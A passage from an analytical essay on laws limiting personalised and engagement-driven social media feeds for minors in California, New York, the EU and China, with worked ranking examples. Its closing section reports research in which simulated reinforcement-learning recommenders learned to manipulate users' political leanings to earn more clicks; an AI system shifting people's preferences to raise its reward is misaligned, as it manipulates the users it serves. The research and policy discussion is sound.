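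Courts have blocked several other parts of SB 976, including its limits on notifications and its default hiding of like counts, but the rules on feeds stand for now. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend them for TikTok, which has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

The California Attorney General may miss the Act's 1 January deadline for adopting the detailed regulations. The Attorney General proposed them in May 2026 and was still reviewing public comments in late November, according to the office's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has up to 30 working days to review them. The companies' duty to establish users' ages begins on 1 January even if the regulations are late.

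### New York's version

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in June 2024, uses nearly the same definition and also lets parents of under-18s consent. The ban could not begin until the state's Attorney General had written rules. She released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 25 January 2027. Adults will then have to prove their age to keep their usual feeds (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*).

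The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) differs from California's text in small but practical ways. It exempts posts from groups and pages the user has joined, as well as from accounts they follow, and it attaches no condition about autoplay. Its definition of media leaves out audio. It also sets no daily time limit, so a parent's consent restores the whole feed.

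The bill's statement of intent distinguishes users' deliberate choices, such as whom they follow and what they like, from behaviour they may not be aware of, such as how long they look at something. But the ban stops companies from ranking a teenager's feed by either her likes or the time she spends on each video. Following someone counts as a request for that person's posts. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, the final rules also count a user's subscriptions among her interactions. It seems, then, that a platform may show her posts from the accounts she follows but may not use that list to find similar accounts she doesn't follow.

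Both states' laws cover only services that provide addictive feeds as a "significant part" of what they offer. Under New York's rules, a service meets this test if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds over any six-month period. A numerical threshold is easier to apply than the phrase alone, but this one is an average across all users, so a messaging app on which adults mostly chat and teenagers mostly scroll through a video tab could fall below it.

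In NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, an official of the technology trade group says that the state "doesn't need to replace parents". This objection is weak against a law that lets parents decide, but stronger against California's second statute.

### A ban that parents cannot lift

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, which bans platforms from providing an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16. According to *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026), the law names addictive feeds and autoplay as such features and lets the Attorney General add others. Its definition of an addictive feed closely follows SB 976, with similar exceptions, but it makes no exception for parental consent.

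The new law also describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". If a court decides that the state must prove each feed fits this description, AB 1709 will be much harder to enforce than SB 976, which applies based only on what data the company used. If it is enough that feeds are on the law's list of addictive features, the description makes no difference for feeds.

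When the bill passed the State Assembly in May, it barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms that use addictive feeds, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026). Lawmakers later amended it so that a child may keep an account without the forbidden features. The digital rights group EFF argued that the amended bill was still a ban on social media for under-16s. That overstates what the text requires, but the bill could have that effect in practice if companies choose not to offer such accounts, because they must then delete the child's account and the associated personal data.

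| | SB 976 (California) | SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | AB 1709 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age protected | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Can a parent allow the feed? | Yes, for an hour a day by default | Yes | No |
| May the platform turn minors away? | Yes | No, it must offer the service without the feed | Yes |
| Who can sue to enforce it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General or a local public prosecutor |
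| Civil penalty | The Act names no sum | Up to $5,000 per violation | Up to $50,000 per child if knowing, $25,000 if negligent |

Penalties under AB 1709 grow with the number of children affected, so a platform that knowingly gave addictive feeds to 100,000 children could face up to $5 billion. The court must, however, consider the platform's size, the violation's seriousness and duration, and any good-faith effort to comply. Families cannot sue under the law. New York's penalty is smaller, but the state can also ask a court to take the profits from a violation and order the company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully.

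Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, regulates the data more directly. It limits what companies may collect about minors as well as how they may use it, whereas SB 976 and the SAFE for Kids Act leave a company free to record a teenager's viewing for other purposes. The Vermont act lets a feed use a minor's data if the data is a search, a privacy or accessibility setting, or an express request. The request may name a category of media, so the skateboarding fan could have her standing topic.

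### The European choice of feed

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system without profiling, but they may also offer a profiled feed and make it the default, for minors as well as adults. The DSA's test is whether a feed uses profiling, which differs from the American test because a feed can use personal data without profiling anyone. For example, a feed that lists the latest posts from accounts a teenager follows uses her data without predicting anything about her.

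The DSA is stricter about advertising than about feeds. As Hales and Hawkins note, it prohibits advertisements that rely on profiling minors. The prohibition applies once a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, even if a parent consents. Under the DSA, a platform may therefore use a 14-year-old's viewing history to choose her next video, but not to choose which trainers to advertise to her. The proposed EU KIDS Act would limit the behavioural data that minors' feeds may use.

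In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to reach and kept returning users to the profiled one. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose their feed, and to preserve that choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. The court considered a choice that does not last to be contrary to the purpose of the DSA. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. The order is provisional because it was made in summary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal. The ruling leaves the profiled feed as the default, so it helps only users who look for the alternative.

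### What can replace the profile

Without a profile, a company can still order posts in several ways.

| Method | What determines the feed | Position under SB 976 without consent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | Whom she follows and when they posted | Lawful if videos do not start by themselves | Empty until she follows someone |
| Popularity | How users in general respond | Lawful, since it uses nothing about her | Favours whatever grips most people |
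| Topic of the current item | What is on the screen now | Unclear | Can lead from one sad video to another |
| Search | The words she types | Lawful if the company does not store them with her account | She has to know what to look for |

Chronological order suits a service built around friends better than one built around strangers. A teenager who follows her classmates on Instagram will find their posts, but a new TikTok user who follows nobody has no posts to put in order. In its complaint against SB 976, which Rijo describes, TikTok says that Americans uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025, too many for anyone to sift through. For long-time users, the list of followed accounts also preserves some of the old feed's influence, as Gauthier and colleagues found among adults on X.

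The legal doubt about topics arises from the exception for information that the company does not store. This exception does not cover information about the user's previous interactions with other people's posts. If a girl opens a skateboarding video and the next recommendation is another one, the company could say that it matched two videos and learned nothing about her. A regulator could reply that the second video appeared because she had opened the first. The question matters for safety because matching each video to the last can lead a child from one sad video to a long series of them, even if the company stores no profile.

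Hales and Hawkins object that personalised and non-personalised feeds differ only in degree, since even a plain feed needs a user's location, device type or internet address to work properly. They add that platforms must know something about their users to protect the children among them. The statutes address most of these objections. California lets a feed use technical data, as well as signals that a user is a minor, and both states let companies restrict objectionable material in good faith. A platform can therefore keep violent videos from all its 13-year-olds. The good-faith clause may also let it use one girl's history to hold back another dieting video after she has seen twenty that day, but this is less clear.

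### The three videos without her data

Suppose the company in the earlier example can no longer use any data about the teenager. It keeps its engagement weights, 1 for finishing a video and 0.5 for liking it, but replaces her probabilities with averages over all users. Like her probabilities, these averages are invented. Video B is about a hobby that few people share, and C is a comedy clip that most people enjoy more than she does.

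| Video | Finishes, all users | Likes, all users | Score from her data | Score from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A stays first. C rises to second place, and B, the video she was most likely to call worth her time, falls to last. If she watches only the top two, she will on average finish 1.2 videos instead of 1.4 and value 0.7 instead of 0.9. The rule has made the feed slightly less absorbing for her, but also less useful. If the company had kept her data and moved the weight from finishing to her later verdict, the top two would have been B and C, and she would on average have finished 0.8 videos and valued 1.2.

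The rule would work better with different averages. Suppose only 30% of users finish A, a sad video that holds her attention because she is depressed. Its score from averages is then 0.35, and it drops to last place. Taking away the profile works best against material that grips a vulnerable minority, which is the danger Amnesty tested for, and does little against material that grips nearly everyone. A feed can also recommend some sad videos before it knows anything about a user's tastes, as happened with Amnesty's French accounts.

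### Clarity and its price

The great advantage of a rule on data is that people can understand and check it without deciding what a good feed would maximise or proving what a company intended. An investigator could register two accounts in California as 15-year-olds without parental consent, use one to watch only football and the other only sad videos, and compare their recommendations. Random variation would produce some differences, but if one feed filled with football and the other with sad videos, the company would have to explain which exception allowed it. People will dispute borderline cases, for instance over topics, but courts are used to deciding what a clause means.

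A rule limiting the personal data a feed can draw on may also reduce how much people use the platform. Chronological feeds had that effect on adults in the 2020 experiment with Meta, but no comparable experiment has studied teenagers.

The companies object most to what the rule removes. Meta told a court in August 2026 that without quick relief from SB 976 it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). The California Attorney General replies that young people can still search, follow or block sources, and see posts in chronological order. This is a good reply for a teenager who knows what she wants, but it is less convincing for the rural game developer whom Hales and Hawkins describe, since his work reaches other young programmers only if a system predicts that they would like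 it. Letting users state their interests would recover part of this benefit. Substack asks new users to choose categories, which then shape their recommendations. Hales and Hawkins caution that few people keep such preferences up to date and that a choice made when opening an account may not fit a child a year later. SB 976 appears to forbid even this substitute unless a parent consents, which seems to be a drafting flaw, because a chosen topic reveals none of the involuntary behaviour that worried the legislators.

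The effect of a consent law depends on how many parents consent. Evergreen Economics assumes, following New York's own analysis, that a third of users aged 13 to 17 will ask for consent and that a quarter of the parents they ask will start the process. At most one teenager in twelve would then keep a personalised feed. Both rates were assumed in order to estimate costs, and nobody has measured the real ones. If they are roughly right, the consent laws will be almost equivalent to bans on personalised feeds for teenagers. If most parents instead agree without much thought, the main protection left in California will be the one-hour default, and teenagers in New York will have the same feed as before.

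Consent also depends on what kind of parents a child has. Hales and Hawkins point out that some parents do not understand the settings, and that a child in an unsupportive or abusive home may rely on recommendations to find help she cannot ask for at home. Both states have tried to reduce this danger. Platforms in New York must get a minor's agreement before contacting a parent, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). California's proposed rules let minors decide whether they want their parents to know, according to the Attorney General's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. Neither law requires a company to give parents access to the child's account. A teenager who fears her parents' reaction can therefore avoid involving them, but she must give up the feed to do so.

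The European option depends instead on the child knowing that the platform is profiling her, finding the other feed and preferring it. Most of the youngest respondents in Amnesty's French poll did not know about such profiling, so few of them are likely to look for a way to stop it. Making the unprofiled feed the default for minors would solve this without involving parents, and a 16-year-old who wanted recommendations could switch them on. AB 1709 does not rely on anyone's choice, but it prevents a 15-year-old from having a personalised feed even if her parents have thought about it and want her to have one.

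## Rules on what a feed may optimise for

Laws such as California's SB 976 let a company maximise whatever it likes, as long as it ranks posts without the teenager's data. In the three-video example, the video she would have valued most fell to last place when her data was removed, but rose to first when the ranking gave less weight to whether she would finish a video and more to how she would later judge it. The proposed EU KIDS Act would require a change of weights, so a company could still use facts about a 15-year-old to rank posts for her but would have to rely mainly on what she asks for.

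### What Article 10 would require

Article 10 of the proposal covers recommender systems, and Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out its duties. Companies must design recommendations for minors so that the system does not exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention. They must also evaluate the system with metrics that capture quality, safety and mental health. Four more specific duties follow:

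- to give priority and "primary weight" to preferences that users explicitly state;
- to switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit engagement-based signals from a minor's behaviour;
- not to rely on personal data collected outside the service;
- not to expose minors to suggested content that puts their privacy, safety or security at risk, including content that becomes risky through repetition.

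The general duty not to exploit attention will be hard to apply on its own. Every feed competes for attention, as do teachers and novelists, and engineers cannot tell from the word "exploit" which ways of doing so are prohibited. A regulator could apply the duty most easily with evidence of what a company knew, such as a memo showing that it launched a ranking change despite knowing that the change kept depressed teenagers scrolling.

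The duty on metrics affects how companies test their feeds. A company that chooses between two versions by seeing which one teenagers use longer is still optimising for engagement, even if its ranking score contains no engagement term. Article 10 would require it to measure quality, safety and mental health as well, which is a weaker duty than having to act on the results.

The limit on outside data would stop a company from choosing a girl's videos based on her visits to dieting websites. Regulators would have to decide where a service ends, for example whether her Instagram history counts as outside data on Facebook, since Meta owns both.

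The duty on repetition responds to what Amnesty found on TikTok, where many of the sad videos would have been harmless one at a time. To obey it, a company must count how many such videos it has shown a user. The count need not include how the user reacted, so it seems compatible with switching off implicit signals. Someone must still decide what counts as a dieting video and how many are too many. Dreyer observes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the proposal deals almost entirely with the design of services rather than content, which makes it less dependent on each country's cultural standards. The duty on repetition is an exception because it requires judgments about content.

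Much depends on the term "implicit engagement-based signals", which Recital 28 defines. Recitals explain an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they cannot create duties by themselves. In Rijo's summary, the clearest case is a recommendation based on how long a minor watched something. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors use the same term, and according to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the guidelines' examples include watch time and click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who open it).

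"By default" implies that someone may switch these signals back on, so Article 10 does not ban them outright. It can also affect adults because the design duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*. An adult who declines an age check would therefore get the same feed as a teenager.

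### Where the idea came from

China was the first large country to regulate the goals of recommender systems. Its Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 bars companies from using models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption, and Article 18 bars recommendations that induce internet addiction in minors. Users may switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the labels a company has attached to them.

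The Chinese rule prohibits a result, whichever signals or weights produce it. This makes it hard to evade by renaming a metric, but a company cannot tell from the text whether its model complies. Officials have wide discretion to decide that. The fine for breaching Article 8 is small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), though officials can also order a service to stop publishing new material.

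The European approach owes more to researchers. In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Better Feeds*, a guide by academics and former platform employees. It recommends that companies disclose the data and weights behind their feeds, and that minors' feeds maximise "long-term user value" by default. In its comments on the EU's draft guidelines, the institute defines this as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". If a boy lingers on videos of arguments but wants to learn the guitar, a feed with this objective should show him more guitar lessons and fewer arguments, even if he watches for less time.

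The guidelines became stricter between the draft and the final version. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's draft asked platforms to prioritise explicit signals, such as survey answers, over implicit ones. In the final text of July 2025, the Commission asks platforms to use implicit signals only when this is in the child's best interests, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, and to give users' feedback a "lasting impact" on their feeds. Recommender systems should also not capture all or most of what minors do on a platform. The institute had wanted the Commission to require platforms to optimise feeds for long-term user value, but the final text mostly regulates the signals that feeds use.

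Although these are only guidelines, the European Commission commits itself in its *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) to applying them when it judges whether a platform has met the DSA's binding duty to protect minors. A platform that ignores them therefore risks being found in breach, although it may meet the duty by other means. Following all of them does not guarantee compliance, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the duty authoritatively.

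In autumn 2025 the European Parliament's internal market and consumer committee called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) asked for such systems to be off by default, which is closer to the Commission's proposal.

| Text | Legal standing | What it asks of the objective |
|---|---|---|
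| China's provisions | In force since March 2022 | No models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption |
| *Better Feeds* | Recommendations by experts | Maximise long-term user value, by default for minors |
| DSA guidelines | Not binding, but a benchmark for enforcing a binding duty | No reliance on implicit signals unless it serves the child's best interests |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 10 | Proposal | Primary weight for stated preferences, with implicit signals off by default |

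### Testing other objectives

The most direct public comparison of engagement with stated preferences comes from Twitter, now X. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues report it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the top posts from their ranked feeds and those they would have seen in a chronological feed. They then answered questions about each post, such as whether it expressed anger, how it made them feel about their political opponents and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

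Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall but did not prefer the political posts it selected, so engagement was a poorer guide to what they wanted in political posts than in posts overall.

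Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts in each user's feed by whether the user had said they wanted to see them. The posts at the top were less angry, partisan and hostile, but more likely to agree with the user's politics. A feed built on stated preferences may therefore show people fewer opposing political views, and a teenager who chooses her own topics may see fewer views she would not have chosen.

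This alternative feed was hypothetical, covered only adults, and used answers that people had actually given. A platform would have to predict most of those answers, as several companies already do. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explained that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". This objective penalises time spent on videos that viewers regret, but it still rewards two hours of highly rated videos more than one.

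*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a trial in which Meta asked viewers how well a short video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier method had marked a video as interesting to someone, the viewer agreed less than half the time. The engineers trained a model on the survey answers and gave its predictions a modest influence on the ranking. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

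People used the improved feed more, which is a problem for a legislator who hopes that ranking by stated preferences will get teenagers off their phones. When Facebook earlier tried demoting posts that were bad for the world, people used it less. The results may differ because users were asked different questions, since a video can match someone's interests perfectly without doing them any good. If a law requires survey-based ranking but lets the company write the survey, the company still decides much of what the feed optimises for.

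Many of these experiments never become public, so a review by people with inside knowledge is useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, compares claims by experts from platforms and universities with published evidence. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement increases user retention, and that adding survey answers and measures of quality can increase it further. Few people use feed controls, but the preferences they express with them agree well with surveys.

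User controls also need to change what the feed recommends. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) followed more than 20,000 YouTube users through a browser extension and compared recommendations to users who had rejected a video with those to a control group. Tapping "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, a dislike prevented 12%, and "Don't recommend channel", the most effective control, prevented 43%. A duty to give explicit signals primary weight would be valuable here even without more survey answers, because these users had already stated a preference and YouTube had mostly kept recommending similar videos.

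### Measuring long-term value

*Better Feeds* recommends holdout experiments, in which a company keeps a random group of users on a different system for months. The best published examples concern advertising, but they show why the length of the experiment matters. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov varied the number of advertisements that almost 35 million listeners heard on the music service Pandora. More advertisements made people listen less, and after 21 months the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

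Google used long experiments to change what it optimised for in search advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang describe how people who saw more or worse advertisements in search results gradually learned to ignore them. When Google counted the resulting loss of later revenue as well as immediate revenue, it found that it was showing too many advertisements and halved the number in mobile search.

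In both cases the company's long-term interest was closer to the user's than its short-term interest was. But Pandora measured listening and Google measured clicks, and neither is long-term user value as *Better Feeds* uses the term. A teenager who still opens an app every day after a year may be glad to have it or unable to stop, and her visits look the same either way, so anyone running a holdout experiment on minors would have to ask them how they are doing.

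The test would also have to be large. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. The studies of social media as a whole found average effects of around 0.05 standard deviations. To detect an effect that size with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), a company would need about 6,300 teenagers in each group. If changing the objective had an effect of only 0.02 standard deviations, the company would need about 39,000 in each group. The largest platforms have enough teenagers for this, but few outside researchers could recruit that many. Article 10's duty to measure mental health could therefore produce evidence that would otherwise be hard to get, provided that companies run the tests for long enough and publish the results.

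### What counts as a stated preference

The day after the Commission published its proposal, Margraf, Brandhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Europäische Union*, welcomed its general approach but thought it unclear whether it could be put into practice. One difficulty with Article 10 is that some everyday actions are partly explicit signals and partly implicit ones.

YouTube's engineers classed likes as explicit feedback, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, in its comments on the draft guidelines, grouped likes and saves with clicks as engagement. If likes count as stated preferences, a company could give them primary weight and change little about a feed that already optimises for them. Counting users' comments this way would be even worse. Commenting takes more effort than liking, but on Facebook after 2018, giving weight to comments favoured posts that made people angry.

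A workable test might be whether the user acted to change her feed. Choosing a topic, tapping "show me less" and following an account all pass. A like or a comment usually fails, because it is meant for the person who posted the video or for the user's friends. Companies could then invite her to turn a like into a request, for instance by asking whether she wants more videos like it. Some teenagers would tap yes without thinking, but they would at least know what the button does.

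In Rijo's account, Article 10 switches off implicit signals drawn from a minor's behaviour, but a company might still be able to optimise a minor's feed for watch time using data from adults. Suppose it trains a model on adults to predict which skateboarding videos people finish, and uses it to rank videos for a girl who has chosen skateboarding as a topic. The feed uses her stated preference and nothing about her behaviour, yet it still maximises watch time within that topic. The general duty not to exploit attention might cover this, but the company would have a good argument that the specific rule permits it.

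Legislators could close this gap by forbidding companies to maximise predicted watch time in minors' feeds, regardless of whose data they use. This would make it harder to filter out broken, misleading and boring videos, because completion rates help to identify them. A narrower rule could let companies use adults' behaviour to remove poor videos but not to choose among good ones, although engineers and regulators would then argue about which videos are poor.

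Surveys avoid these ambiguities but produce little data. If a platform asks about one view in 100, and one viewer in 50 answers, it gets one answer for every 5,000 views. It needs about 384 answers, or 1.9 million views, to estimate within five percentage points the share of viewers who thought a video was worth their time. Popular videos get that many views, but the hobby video B in the earlier example never will, so the platform must guess how people would rate B from their ratings of similar videos.

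People can also manipulate surveys. Creators can urge their fans to give five stars, and opponents can organise to mark a video as a waste of time. The company can influence the result less visibly by choosing what to ask and when. If it asks only at the end of a long session, it misses everyone who left in disgust after two minutes. Children may give the answer they think an adult wants, or tap anything to dismiss the question.

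### When primary weight changes nothing

Sparse answers also make a company's predictions bunch around the average, because it has little information about what a teenager would say. In the example of the three videos, suppose the company predicts that she would call A worth her time with probability 0.45, B with probability 0.50 and C with probability 0.48. Her true probabilities are still 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, but the company does not know that. It gives the stated-preference prediction a weight of 0.6 and finishing a weight of 0.4, so stated preferences have the primary weight in the formula.

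| Video | Predicted stated preference | Predicted to finish | Score (0.6 and 0.4) | Score with all users' finishing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

A, the video she is most likely to finish and least likely to value, still comes first, because a signal's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. Between the highest and lowest video, the stated-preference term differs by only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, while the finishing term differs by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, eight times as much. B would overtake A only if the weight on stated preferences rose above about 0.89. If the company knew her true probabilities, a weight of 0.6 would be enough, and B would score 0.62 to A's 0.48.

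Article 10 would prevent this formula when implicit signals are off, because the teenager's own finishing probabilities could not enter the score. The problem could still arise if she switched the signals back on, perhaps because the app keeps suggesting it. A company working under the DSA guidelines might also decide that using her watch history was in her best interests. Or it might replace her finishing probabilities with the averages for all users given earlier (0.7, 0.4 and 0.6), reasoning that these are not drawn from a minor's behaviour. With these averages, A is first again and B drops to last, as the last column shows.

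Article 10's duties are also in tension with each other. Platforms usually predict survey answers from viewing history. If the rule switches that history off for minors, the predictions will become less accurate and vary less, so even a small engagement term could outweigh them. If platforms may instead use the history to predict minors' stated preferences, the predictions will improve, but platforms will keep collecting the record that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

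One fix is to put the signals on a common scale before weighting them, by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B then scores 0.57, A −0.24 and C −0.33, so B comes first. But rescaling magnifies errors as well as information. If the small differences between 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50 are mostly noise, the company will be ranking her videos partly at random.

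A better definition would say that stated preferences have primary weight only if removing every other signal would leave the top of most minors' feeds largely the same. The formula in the table fails this test, because removing the finishing signal would move B from second place to first and A to last. The law would also need to set a minimum accuracy for the predictions, or a company could pass by ranking on bad guesses. To enforce both requirements, a regulator would need to see how the system behaves with real users, since the weights alone would not show whether a company met them.

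### Forbidding an objective or prescribing one

Article 10 restricts an objective that the Commission considers harmful and specifies what should mostly replace it. The Parliament's committee has proposed only the restriction, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute only the replacement.

The theoretical case for forbidding feeds to optimise for engagement comes from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), in which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user who acts partly on impulse and partly on judgement. She may stay longer because the content is better or because it is harder to resist. A platform that sees only how long she stays cannot tell which, so maximising her time may make her worse off. Engagement is still a useful measure, as the slight preference for ranked posts on Twitter suggests, but it is least reliable for people whose impulses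 and judgement diverge most. There are good reasons to think that many adolescents are among them.

Forbidding an objective also leaves companies free to find a better one and keeps the state from deciding what a good feed contains. But companies can switch to a substitute. A 2017 rule against maximising passive viewing would not have stopped Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which rewarded comments and reshares instead. A ban on optimising for "engagement" in general would cover that case, but the law would then have to define engagement, and a broad definition could include a teenager's request for more guitar lessons.

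Supporters of prescribing an objective reply that a company barred from maximising watch time will maximise something else, and lawmakers should decide what that is. *Better Feeds* proposes long-term user value, which is an attractive goal but a vague legal standard. Nobody can directly observe a 13-year-old's aspirations, and they may change within months. A company would have to choose a proxy, which may stop reflecting long-term value once engineers are rewarded for raising it. Retention is the most tempting choice because companies already measure it, and it also best suits their revenue.

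A government with the power to set the aims of feeds can also use it to decide what people should see. Article 6 of China's 2022 provisions, for example, requires companies to uphold mainstream values and use their algorithms to spread "positive energy". The EU proposal is far from this, since stated preferences leave the choice with the user. But "quality", one of the outcomes companies would measure under Article 10, could become a judgement about content if regulators define it loosely. In the United States, prescribing an objective would also invite a free-speech challenge.

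A strict ban on implicit signals can harm the children it is meant to protect. If a girl keeps rewatching videos about self-harm, her behaviour may be the only warning the company gets, since she is unlikely to report it in a survey. Hales and Hawkins (2026) make the general point, in a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, that every restriction on personalisation involves a trade-off. The exception for best interests in the DSA guidelines would let a company use her rewatching to show her fewer such videos. But almost any company can argue that personalisation serves children's interests, so the exception is open to abuse. Limiting it to reducing or removing content would keep the benefit and make the exception harder to abuse. Explicit requests for harmful videos, like those in the Molly Rose Foundation's tests, would need a limit too.

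The evidence on objectives is better than it was when China wrote its rules, but it supports only modest claims. Ranking by stated preferences can make a feed less hostile and more satisfying to adults. No published experiment has tested whether it improves minors' mental health, and Meta's trial suggests that it may not reduce the time they spend. This uncertainty is a reason not to write a detailed formula into law. A more reasonable law would stop companies from maximising minors' attention, let each choose a replacement objective, and require each to publish its measure and compare the new feed with the old one in a long holdout experiment. Companies would at first choose measures that made them look good. If they had to keep the same measure for several years and publish the results for minors separately, a regulator could at least see whether teenagers with the new feed were doing any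 better than those without it.

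## Rules against systems that learn to change their users

A company could obey every duty in Article 10 of the proposed EU KIDS Act and still train its software to keep a teenager satisfied over a year. The software could do this by finding videos that suit her, or by changing her tastes until she is content with whatever the company has most of. When recommendations change what a user wants, researchers call it a preference shift.

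The worry is that a company may train software in a way that rewards shifting users' preferences, so that the software gets better at it even though nobody at the company asked for that. Every feed shifts its users' preferences a little, as books and friends do, and that alone is not the worry here.

### Reward over many steps

Most of the ranking described so far scores each post only by the user's predicted response to it. Reinforcement learning instead trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of choices. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), YouTube and Meta have led some of the work on using it for recommendations.

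Four terms describe such a system:

- The state (s) is the situation before a choice. For a feed it includes what the user wants at that moment.
- The action (a) is the item or set of items the software recommends.
- The reward (r) is the number the company assigns to the result, such as 1 for a finished video and 0 for a skipped one.
- The horizon (H) is the number of steps over which the software adds up its reward.

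Engineers train the software to maximise the total reward, r1 + r2 + … + rH. They often multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay, so the total over two steps becomes r1 + γr2. If γ is 0, only the next response counts, but if γ is above 0, the software can also gain from an action that improves the next state, which includes the user.

Suppose a feed can show a girl one of two kinds of video, X or Y, and the reward is the probability that she finishes it. X earns 0.5 each time and does not change her preferences. Y earns 0.4 the first time and 0.9 every time after that, because watching it has changed what she wants.

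| Number of showings | Total from X | Total from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

A feed that optimises for only one step shows her X. A feed that optimises over two steps shows her Y, given any discount factor above 0.25. The software can learn to do this without being programmed to account for changing tastes, simply by trying both sequences on enough people and comparing the totals.

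The totals also don't show whether the change is bad for her. Y could be dieting videos that she watches more and more anxiously, or guitar lessons that bore her until she can play a song.

A company cannot tell directly from its records what a user wants. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The company has the same record for both, but an article on federal politics would interest only Alice.

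### What simulated feeds learned to do

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates users' opinions to get more engagement later. To see whether software would learn to do this, they built a small simulated news feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever the feed showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side. This rule is a crude version of a finding from research on real social media users.

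The software used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and made 30 recommendations to each user. It learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed left-wing users a mixture of centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the second half of the recommendations, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

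A much cruder program did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks. The manipulative strategy therefore improved the software's results very little, yet retraining kept producing it. Forbidding such a strategy might cost a company little, which is encouraging for regulators. But a company couldn't rule out tampering by pointing out that it had hardly profited from it.

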